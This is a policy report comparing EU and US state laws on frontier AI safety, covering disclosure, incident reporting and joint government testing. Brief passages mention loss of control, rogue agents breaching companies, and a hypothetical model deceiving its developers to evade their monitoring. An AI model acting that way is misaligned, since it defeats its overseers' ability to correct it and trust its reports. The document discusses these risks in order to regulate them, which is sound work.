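# Prospects for US-EU regulatory cooperation on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

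## Who regulates frontier AI in Europe and the United States, and what cooperation could mean

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, and the best known (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are American. The European Union regulates these models through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds any provider placing a model on the EU market. The United States has no comparable federal statute. The White House negotiates with developers and pressures them, while a few states, beginning with California, have passed laws requiring developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. Regulatory cooperation here means anything the two sides might do together about those risks, from a phone call between officials to a single set of rules.

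### Catastrophic risk, and why Europe cares about a Californian model

Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or loss of human control. US and EU officials focus mainly on three dangers. A model might give expert-level help to someone who wants to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might make cyberattacks easier for beginners or help skilled attackers do more damage. People might also lose control of a model, which the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on the website of the evaluation group METR, describes as no longer being able to reliably steer, change or switch it off.

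California and the EU define the risks they regulate differently. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term "catastrophic risk" and sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for it. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk." According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act) always requires an assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has counterparts to all of these except manipulation, but the shared risks do not match exactly. For example, SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so that clause does not cover a criminal who directs a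 model step by step. The EU's cyber offense category also includes help given to human attackers.

The word "systemic" also causes some confusion. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, uses "systemic risks" for risks such as labor market disruption, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It puts cyberattacks and loss of control under other headings.

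A model built in California concerns Europe partly because Europeans use it. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are located, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. The model also concerns Europe because a pathogen or computer worm made with its help in one country can do damage in another. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone anywhere can run it and try to remove its safeguards.

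The AI Act's duties depend on whether a model has been placed on the EU market or its developer intends to place it there. They largely don't cover a model that a company runs only in the United States for its own research. California's SB 53 does cover such internal use, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of its risks. California may therefore hold some of the information that European regulators would most want.

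### Who holds power in the EU

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to delegate enforcement to its AI Office (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a frontier developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

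In extreme cases, the EU AI Office can order a model off the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Christoph is less sure that the office has enough staff to use its powers. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and a report he cites from the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Member states have little direct say over frontier models. Their authorities enforce the Act against many other AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out, but they can only ask the Commission to act on general-purpose models. Under the EU treaties, member states remain responsible for national security. This matters for cooperation because the US government treats model testing largely as a national security question, and the AI Office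 has no mandate in that area. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and helps coordinate responses to attacks but cannot give orders to developers.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, authorizes the Commission to negotiate binding international agreements and later concludes them, usually with the European Parliament's consent. The AI Office can take part in technical work with foreign counterparts, but it cannot waive a requirement of the AI Act in exchange for a US concession.

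### Who holds power in the United States

Authority is more scattered in the United States than in the EU. The president speaks for the country abroad and directs the federal agencies, but an executive order cannot impose duties on a private company unless a statute supports it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents more often make executive agreements, which are quicker but which a successor can usually abandon.

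The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, cannot compel anyone. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and they do not include loss of control. The statement also directs CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office's obvious partner for testing is therefore under instructions to resist the kind of rules that the AI Office enforces.

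CAISI's standing has since become less clear. In November 2026, PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and reported that its ties to the White House had grown closer, as its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

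The Commerce Department's binding instrument is export control, which lets it stop a company from supplying controlled technology abroad. Under President Biden, the department issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted even allies into tiers for access to American AI chips. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states faced stricter licensing than other EU members, as Calcara and Meyers (2026) recount in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025. Calcara and Meyers find that neither administration consulted allies much, and report worry among European leaders that any part of American policy could change in a deal with China.

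Congress could bind every developer in the country and override, or preempt, state law, but it has passed no statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to restrict state AI laws. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that many legal experts expect court challenges, since the Constitution allows only Congress to preempt state law.

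That leaves the states with the only American laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill that requires independent safety audits. A state can bind a developer under its own law, but the Constitution forbids it to make treaties and restricts its agreements with foreign powers, so in practice states sign non-binding memoranda. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to talk to California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's financial regulator as well as to Washington, and to speak of catastrophic risk or cybersecurity because "AI safety" has become a partisan phrase. This is sensible advice for sharing experience, but it cannot produce a commitment that binds the United States.

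### The change in federal policy

US federal policy on frontier AI has changed direction twice in three years. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Vice President Harris said that day that "technology with global impact requires global action" and promised to build support for additional international rules where necessary, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology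 companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). He did ask for partnership, including international regulatory regimes that would foster AI, so the speech rejected cooperation on European terms more than cooperation itself. The United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a summit statement, the Associated Press (2025) reported, but it remained in the International Network, the group in which government testing bodies cooperate. In 2026 the federal government became involved again, with an executive order on voluntary testing in June and a framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in August. The framework came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). By September the White House had still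 not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), which leaves foreign regulators unable to check how closely the American tests resemble their own.

### Six forms of cooperation

People who call cooperation likely or hopeless often mean different things by the word. The table lists six forms of cooperation, from least to most ambitious. Some of the examples come from outside AI because those forms have no AI example yet.

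| Form | What the two sides do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Each tells the other what it knows and decides alone what to do about it | The AI Office alerts CAISI to a serious incident |
| Joint testing | Their evaluators examine the same model together or divide the work | Members of the International Network run a shared test of a model's hacking skill |
| Common technical standards | Both use the same methods and measures, under separate laws | One procedure for measuring whether a model helps a novice build a biological weapon |
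| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the other's tests or inspections while keeping its own rules | American and European regulators accept each other's inspections of drug factories |
| Equivalence | Compliance with one side's rules counts as compliance with the other's | The EU lets personal data flow to American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework |
| Identical rules | Both enact the same requirements | New York's RAISE Act is almost identical to SB 53, though within one country |

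Regulators can exchange public information without a new law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) already works this way, with advisers nominated by the EU and 29 nations, among others. Confidential reports are harder to share. The AI Act lets the Commission share them with foreign regulators once a confidentiality arrangement is in place. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it names no foreign authority. As the statute is written, a Californian report would have to reach the Commission through the federal government, or the developer would have to send one itself.

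Joint testing requires access to the model, which developers give CAISI voluntarily but the AI Office can require. A developer might well hesitate to give CAISI access if the results could reach an authority that can fine it. The two agencies would probably have to agree on who sees what before testing begins, and they can do so without action by their legislatures.

Common technical standards also need little formal authority, since expert bodies write them and developers adopt them voluntarily. They gain legal weight when a statute refers to them. SB 53 gives them a little by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. In Gundani-Charumbira's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), a conference summary, the policy scholar Joseph Dunne observes that the AI Act and the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency that houses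 CAISI, now have more in common than in conflict. But CAISI's instructions also refer to "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, which fits poorly with writing them jointly.

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, makes the most direct case for these modest forms of cooperation. It sets out four ways AI might develop, depending on where the economic value ends up and how open advanced models are. It finds that cooperation on evaluation, testing and compatible standards would probably serve American strategic interests in all four, though an administration may not see that benefit.

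Mutual recognition requires a formal agreement, which the Council would have to conclude for the EU. Each side also needs an official test or inspection that the other can accept. The US federal government has only voluntary tests for frontier models, so the EU has little to recognize yet. A state audit requirement like the one in Illinois might come closer, but a state could not conclude the agreement.

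A jurisdiction can treat compliance with foreign rules as equivalent to compliance with its own only if its law says so or empowers someone to decide. For incident reporting, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, but not with European law. The AI Act lets developers prove compliance by means other than the Code of Practice, so a company could submit its Californian paperwork in Brussels, but the AI Office would still judge it by European requirements. The EU is careful about equivalence even among its own laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows some of the Act's requirements to be limited where other EU product laws protect people equally well, but the Commission must adopt a further legal act to identify each case.

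The data agreement in the table shows how equivalence can fail. Courts struck down its two predecessors, and it relies on American oversight bodies. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of one of these bodies. Gundani-Charumbira follows the dispute through two courts to the Supreme Court and considers the agreement's foundation unstable. An equivalence decision on frontier models would face the same risk if it relied on CAISI, because one administration changed CAISI's name and mission.

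Identical rules would need legislation on both sides, and probably a treaty to keep them identical. Congress would have to pass a frontier AI statute, and the EU would have to reopen an act it has only just amended. Calcara and Meyers, writing about AI and national security, consider even a looser grand agreement unfeasible for now. They recommend regular talks, formal or informal, so that neither government surprises the other.

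## Safety disclosure laws: the EU code compared with California, New York and Illinois

In September 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Axios that American and European protections on AI keep ending up similar. She called the differences "not so big when we look at it in practice", citing American state laws and court cases. She was speaking at a G20 meeting where the White House was urging governments not to write new AI rules, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

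For frontier models, her view can be tested against the legal texts. The EU has the AI Act and its Code of Practice, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a disclosure law. As of early December 2026, only the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the EU requires

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk. CSET lists the four duties that Article 55 imposes on developers of such models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model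 against theft and attack.

The Code's safety and security chapter expands the AI Act's brief safety and security duties into ten detailed commitments. Most of the large American developers signed it after heavy lobbying over the text, though Meta refused. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

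The Code's central rule determines when a developer may proceed with a model. The developer lists the systemic risks the model could pose, writes scenarios for each, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with criteria it has set in advance. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Because the developer chooses the tiers, the rule's strictness depends on which criteria it can defend to the AI Office.

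Most of this information is in two documents. The first is the safety framework, which describes the developer's general method. It must include an estimate of when the developer will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

The other document, the Model Report, covers a particular model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, calls it the most notable of the chapter's commitments. The developer must justify its decision to proceed and provide all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves, and describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next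 six months. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The developer must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

The EU code lets developers redact a Model Report where national security laws require it, an exception that could matter a good deal for American companies. If US officials classified the results of a test on weapons or hacking, an American developer might have to black out the most important pages of the report it sends to Brussels.

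The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that this requirement doesn't apply if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer failed to find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access and may not punish them for publishing what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

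### The three state laws

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's requirements to publish a framework and undergo an audit take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of it.

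All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and count any later fine-tuning toward the total. A company that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and bears most of the duties. It must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, follow that framework, and summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report for each new model. A smaller company must publish a short report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

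All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with no casualty or damage figure.

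Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for the documents the laws require. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and the ten topics in the Illinois law match California's almost word for word.

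New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to add reporting requirements by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, also states that a developer may argue that someone else caused the harm.

Illinois adds an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency rules. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

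The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The Code's outside evaluators test the model itself, and they might find it dangerous even if the company followed its procedures perfectly. The AI Office could use an Illinois audit to check whether a developer keeps its promises, but not as a substitute for the evaluation that the Code requires.

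| Duty | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | Same as California | Same as California |
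| Risk | Systemic risk, with no minimum figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Unredacted to AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public, with explained redactions | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report on each model | Full report to AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public report by release | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
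| Outside evaluation | Independent tests of the model, with two exceptions | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Same, plus yearly compliance audit |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Internal use | Part of the Model Report for models sold in the EU | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
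| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive; Code discourages retaliation | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | Nothing in this law | Similar to California |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### Two developers under four laws

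Suppose developer A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and has revenue of $200 million. Developer B trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has revenue of $5 billion. Both sell in the EU and in all three states, and both follow the Code.

| Where | What A must file | What B must file |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice to the Commission, safety framework, Model Report and updates, incident reports, public summary of training data | The same |
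| California | Nothing | Public framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nothing | As in California, but with the framework from 2028, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit report |

Developer A is at three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the American one, so it must file the full set of documents with the EU and nothing with the states. The Code lets small and some mid-sized companies give less detail, but whether A qualifies depends on its staff and balance sheet as well as its revenue. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, since that is higher than 3% of its revenue ($6 million). If A stopped selling in the EU, none of the four laws would require it to file anything.

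If A trained the same model with more than another 7 × 10²⁵ operations, it would cross the states' compute threshold and have to give them a short transparency report and reports of any critical incidents. The states still wouldn't require a safety framework, because A's revenue is too low.

Developer B has to comply in all four jurisdictions. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are registration forms that name the company's owners and contacts, and both states charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Mistakes in the EU document could cost B the most, because its largest possible fine there would be $150 million, 150 times California's maximum for one violation.

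Cooperation is hardest for models between the two compute thresholds, such as A's, because the AI Office may learn something alarming about a model on which no state regulator has a file. For models like B's, every regulator will have at least some version of the same information.

### Could one document serve everywhere?

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out a framework for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and the common features of existing company policies. Starting with the Code makes sense because a company can add the few items that only the states require more easily than it can expand a framework based on SB 53 to meet the Code.

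Published company frameworks show where the Code requires more than California law. The Future of Life Institute has compared five frameworks from 2025, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with the Code's governance measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracks persuasion as a category of severe risk. California law allows this, but the Code requires every signatory to set measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which brings it closer to the Code on this point.

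The Code also demands several things that no state does:

- a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next risk tier
- a safety margin, and a halt if the risk is unacceptable
- outside testing of the model, unless one of the two exceptions applies
- detailed records, which the company must keep for at least ten years

A company can safely comply with the Code's governance provisions by giving responsibility for monitoring risk to a senior person who doesn't also run research or products. The state laws require a company to describe its internal governance but let it choose the arrangement.

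The state laws require more public disclosure than the Code. A large developer must publish its whole framework on its website, apart from redactions that it explains, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The state laws also make a developer's own commitments enforceable. California, for example, can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, even where the commitment it broke went well beyond what SB 53 requires. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the published version vague, which gives the AI Office a reason to insist on seeing the full one.

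So B could probably maintain a single framework in two versions, an unredacted one for the AI Office and a redacted one for its website. The reports on each model could also share most of their text, because all three state laws accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, such as the system card developers usually publish with a new model. Companies wrote such documents before any law required them. SB 53's findings describe safety frameworks as an established industry practice, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's measures to existing company practices.

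Shared documents would not make the contents comparable, though. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a tester's request to do something dangerous, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. Another developer could count refusals as failures, report a much lower score, and still comply with all four laws. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make such choices, and that each developer state what it chose. Companies would still set their own scoring rules, but EU and US regulators could at least see why two scores differ.

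Incident reports can't share a single text so easily, because the laws define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy B's model weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, B must tell the AI Office within five days. In California, B need not report the theft, since stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. Now suppose B's model deceives its developers outside any test to get around their monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. B must report this to California within 15 days and, from January, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, even if the model has caused no damage. The Code's deadlines all depend on actual harm or a security breach. The deception might count as a near miss and oblige B to update its Model Report, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that update.

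The deadlines for reporting an incident in which someone dies also differ. The Code gives a company ten days from when it learns that its model was involved, New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, and California gives it 15 days. A company could sensibly adopt an internal policy of sending every report to every regulator by the earliest deadline, which requires no agreement between governments.

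### When federal rules can stand in for state ones

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's own incident-reporting rules. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer declares that it will follow the document, California treats compliance with it as compliance with the state's reporting rules, and a breach of it as a violation of state law. Federal guidance, which is not binding by itself, would therefore bind a company that opted in.

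The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to produce a framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk for California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an equally narrow clause and requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report it files with federal authorities. Illinois lets a designated federal text replace the whole state law, but only if that text also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and no federal rule does.

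All three existing clauses refer only to federal texts, so a legislature would have to amend its law to name the EU's Code. An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, comes close to doing this. The bill, which is separate from SB 315, would protect a developer from liability for mass harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the Code, or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency.

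The bill shows that American lawmakers can easily draft a reference to European rules. But it has a serious policy flaw, because it would protect a developer that agreed to be bound by the European requirements even if the developer did not meet them. SB 53's clause avoids this by treating any breach of the substitute rules as a breach of state law. An amendment naming the Code should do the same.

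Accepting the EU Code in place of state rules would also require dealing with differences in incident reporting. California requires reports within 15 days. The Code's deadlines are as strict or stricter for the harms it lists, but it sets no deadline for cases where a model behaves deceptively and harms nobody. California could keep its own rule for those cases and accept the Code for everything else. New York and Illinois would find it harder to accept the Code because their limit is 72 hours. The Code is faster only when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, for which it allows two days. Under a test of "substantially equivalent or stricter", the Code might pass in California but would probably fail in New York and Illinois.

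The EU will revise the Code, which creates a further drafting problem. Courts in some states object when a legislature adopts in advance whatever another body may write later. A legislature could avoid this objection by letting a state agency designate a particular version of the Code and withdraw the designation if the text became weaker.

### May a state cooperate with Brussels?

California could enact a clause of this kind as state law without the EU's approval. An agreement between California and the EU would raise constitutional questions. Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Read literally, the consent requirement would cover even a short memorandum on sharing incident forms.

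The Supreme Court has read the Compact Clause more narrowly than its text. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it reasoned that Congress needs to approve only agreements that increase the states' political power at the expense of federal supremacy. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld an agreement among states that Congress had never approved, partly because each state could reject the commission's rules and withdraw at any time. Both cases concerned agreements between states, so it's less certain how much freedom they give a state that deals with a foreign government.

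Courts can also strike down a state disclosure law if it interferes with the president's conduct of foreign affairs, and the precedent here is less favorable to California. To help Holocaust survivors and their families, the state had required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four, holding that it interfered with the president's policy of settling such claims through agreements with Germany, Austria and France.

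California's carbon market is the best evidence that cooperation can survive a challenge. The state and the Canadian province of Quebec each cap greenhouse gas emissions and issue permits under their own laws. They linked their markets in 2014, and since then companies in either place have been able to comply using permits issued by the other. Before the link, California's governor had to find that Quebec's program was at least as strict as the state's. SB 53 applies much the same test to federal incident rules.

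The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that California's agreement with Quebec was an unlawful treaty or compact and intruded on foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 and the foreign policy claim that July. The agreement had created no joint authority with power over California, and the state remained free to change its rules or withdraw. The federal government appealed but dropped the case after President Biden took office. No appeals court ruled on it, so the judge's rulings don't bind other judges.

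For frontier AI, the Quebec model would mean parallel rules with a loose written understanding. California could pass a statute to accept incident reports written for the AI Office. The AI Office couldn't fully reciprocate, because it has no power to waive the AI Act, but it could treat a Californian framework or an Illinois audit as evidence when it assesses a developer. Either side could stop at any time, which makes the arrangement weaker but also easier to defend in court.

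EU law leaves some room for this too. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed a French challenge to guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had negotiated with American officials, which both sides had intended to be non-binding. But those officials represented the federal government, and the AI Act's provision on sharing confidential information refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries" without making clear whether an American state's office would count.

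The German Marshall Fund wants European officials to work with state offices including California's Department of Technology. This suggestion is useful because the department must advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider comments from government bodies and thresholds in international standards. The AI Office could submit evidence about what it has learned from models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53 doesn't cover. It could do this without an agreement, since it would only be taking part in a public process. It may soon have evidence to submit, since Stan reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers on 1 September 2026.

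The regulators could also agree on a common form for reporting incidents. The three states require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The Code requires more in an initial report, including the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. A form built on the Code's list, with a line for the state definition, would serve all four regulators, and each could keep its own deadline.

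New York offers the most direct route for sharing confidential information with the EU. California and Illinois may pass incident reports only to American recipients. New York's RAISE Act lets the state's office send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to "other governmental entities", and it doesn't say that those entities must be American. On a plain reading, the office could send the EU's AI Office a summary of the risks from a model that its developer has not released anywhere. The AI Office would have little chance of seeing such a summary under the AI Act.

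New York might not be willing to share confidential information with a foreign regulator. The law permits the office to weigh trade secrets and national security before it shares anything, and a developer would probably object on both grounds. The Justice Department already has a task force for challenging state AI laws, and it would have a stronger case against a state official who sent an American company's confidential risk assessment abroad than it had against the carbon market. The office could start with severe incidents, where the danger to Europeans is clear, and ask the developer's permission first.

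## Joint model testing by governments, from the Trade and Technology Council to the international network

American and EU officials worked together on AI before either side had rules for frontier models. From 2021 to 2024 they met in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and senior officials that also covered export controls, investment screening and supply chains. Since November 2024 they have worked through the International Network, whose members have published the results of three joint tests.

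### The Trade and Technology Council

*Global AI Governance*, a 2024 German Marshall Fund paper by Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, traces the Trade and Technology Council's work on AI standards back to its first meeting in September 2021. The main product of that work was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, from the third meeting in December 2022. In it, the US and EU affirmed that shared democratic values should shape AI and promised to cooperate on international technical standards and tools for measuring risk. The meeting took place days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the roadmap deals with trustworthy AI in general and not with frontier models.

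The council's working group on AI also published a list of terms with agreed definitions. The list was modest but useful, because officials can't compare two risk assessments if they mean different things by "risk" or "evaluation". In 2024 the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, both new at the time, began a technical dialogue. This was the closest the two sides came to bilateral technical talks on frontier models.

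None of this was binding. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the council the main platform for transatlantic coordination on AI but thought the lack of binding commitments limited its impact. The council also had little to do with national security, which left it poorly placed to discuss testing models for weapons or hacking skills. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart expected debates about military AI to run through NATO and intelligence alliances instead.

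The council last met at ministerial level in April 2024. It probably lapsed because no treaty required the two governments to meet, so it depended on ministers who wanted to use it. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart predicted in 2024 that it would lose momentum because the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Parliament had moved to the right. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration has since dealt with Brussels on trade mainly through tariff negotiations.

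Some of the technical work continued in the International Network, which the AI Office and the American institute both joined. In 2023 the two sides had also signed a research arrangement on AI and computing, which GMF's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* counts among the foundations for further cooperation.

### The International Network

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France also has its own seat.

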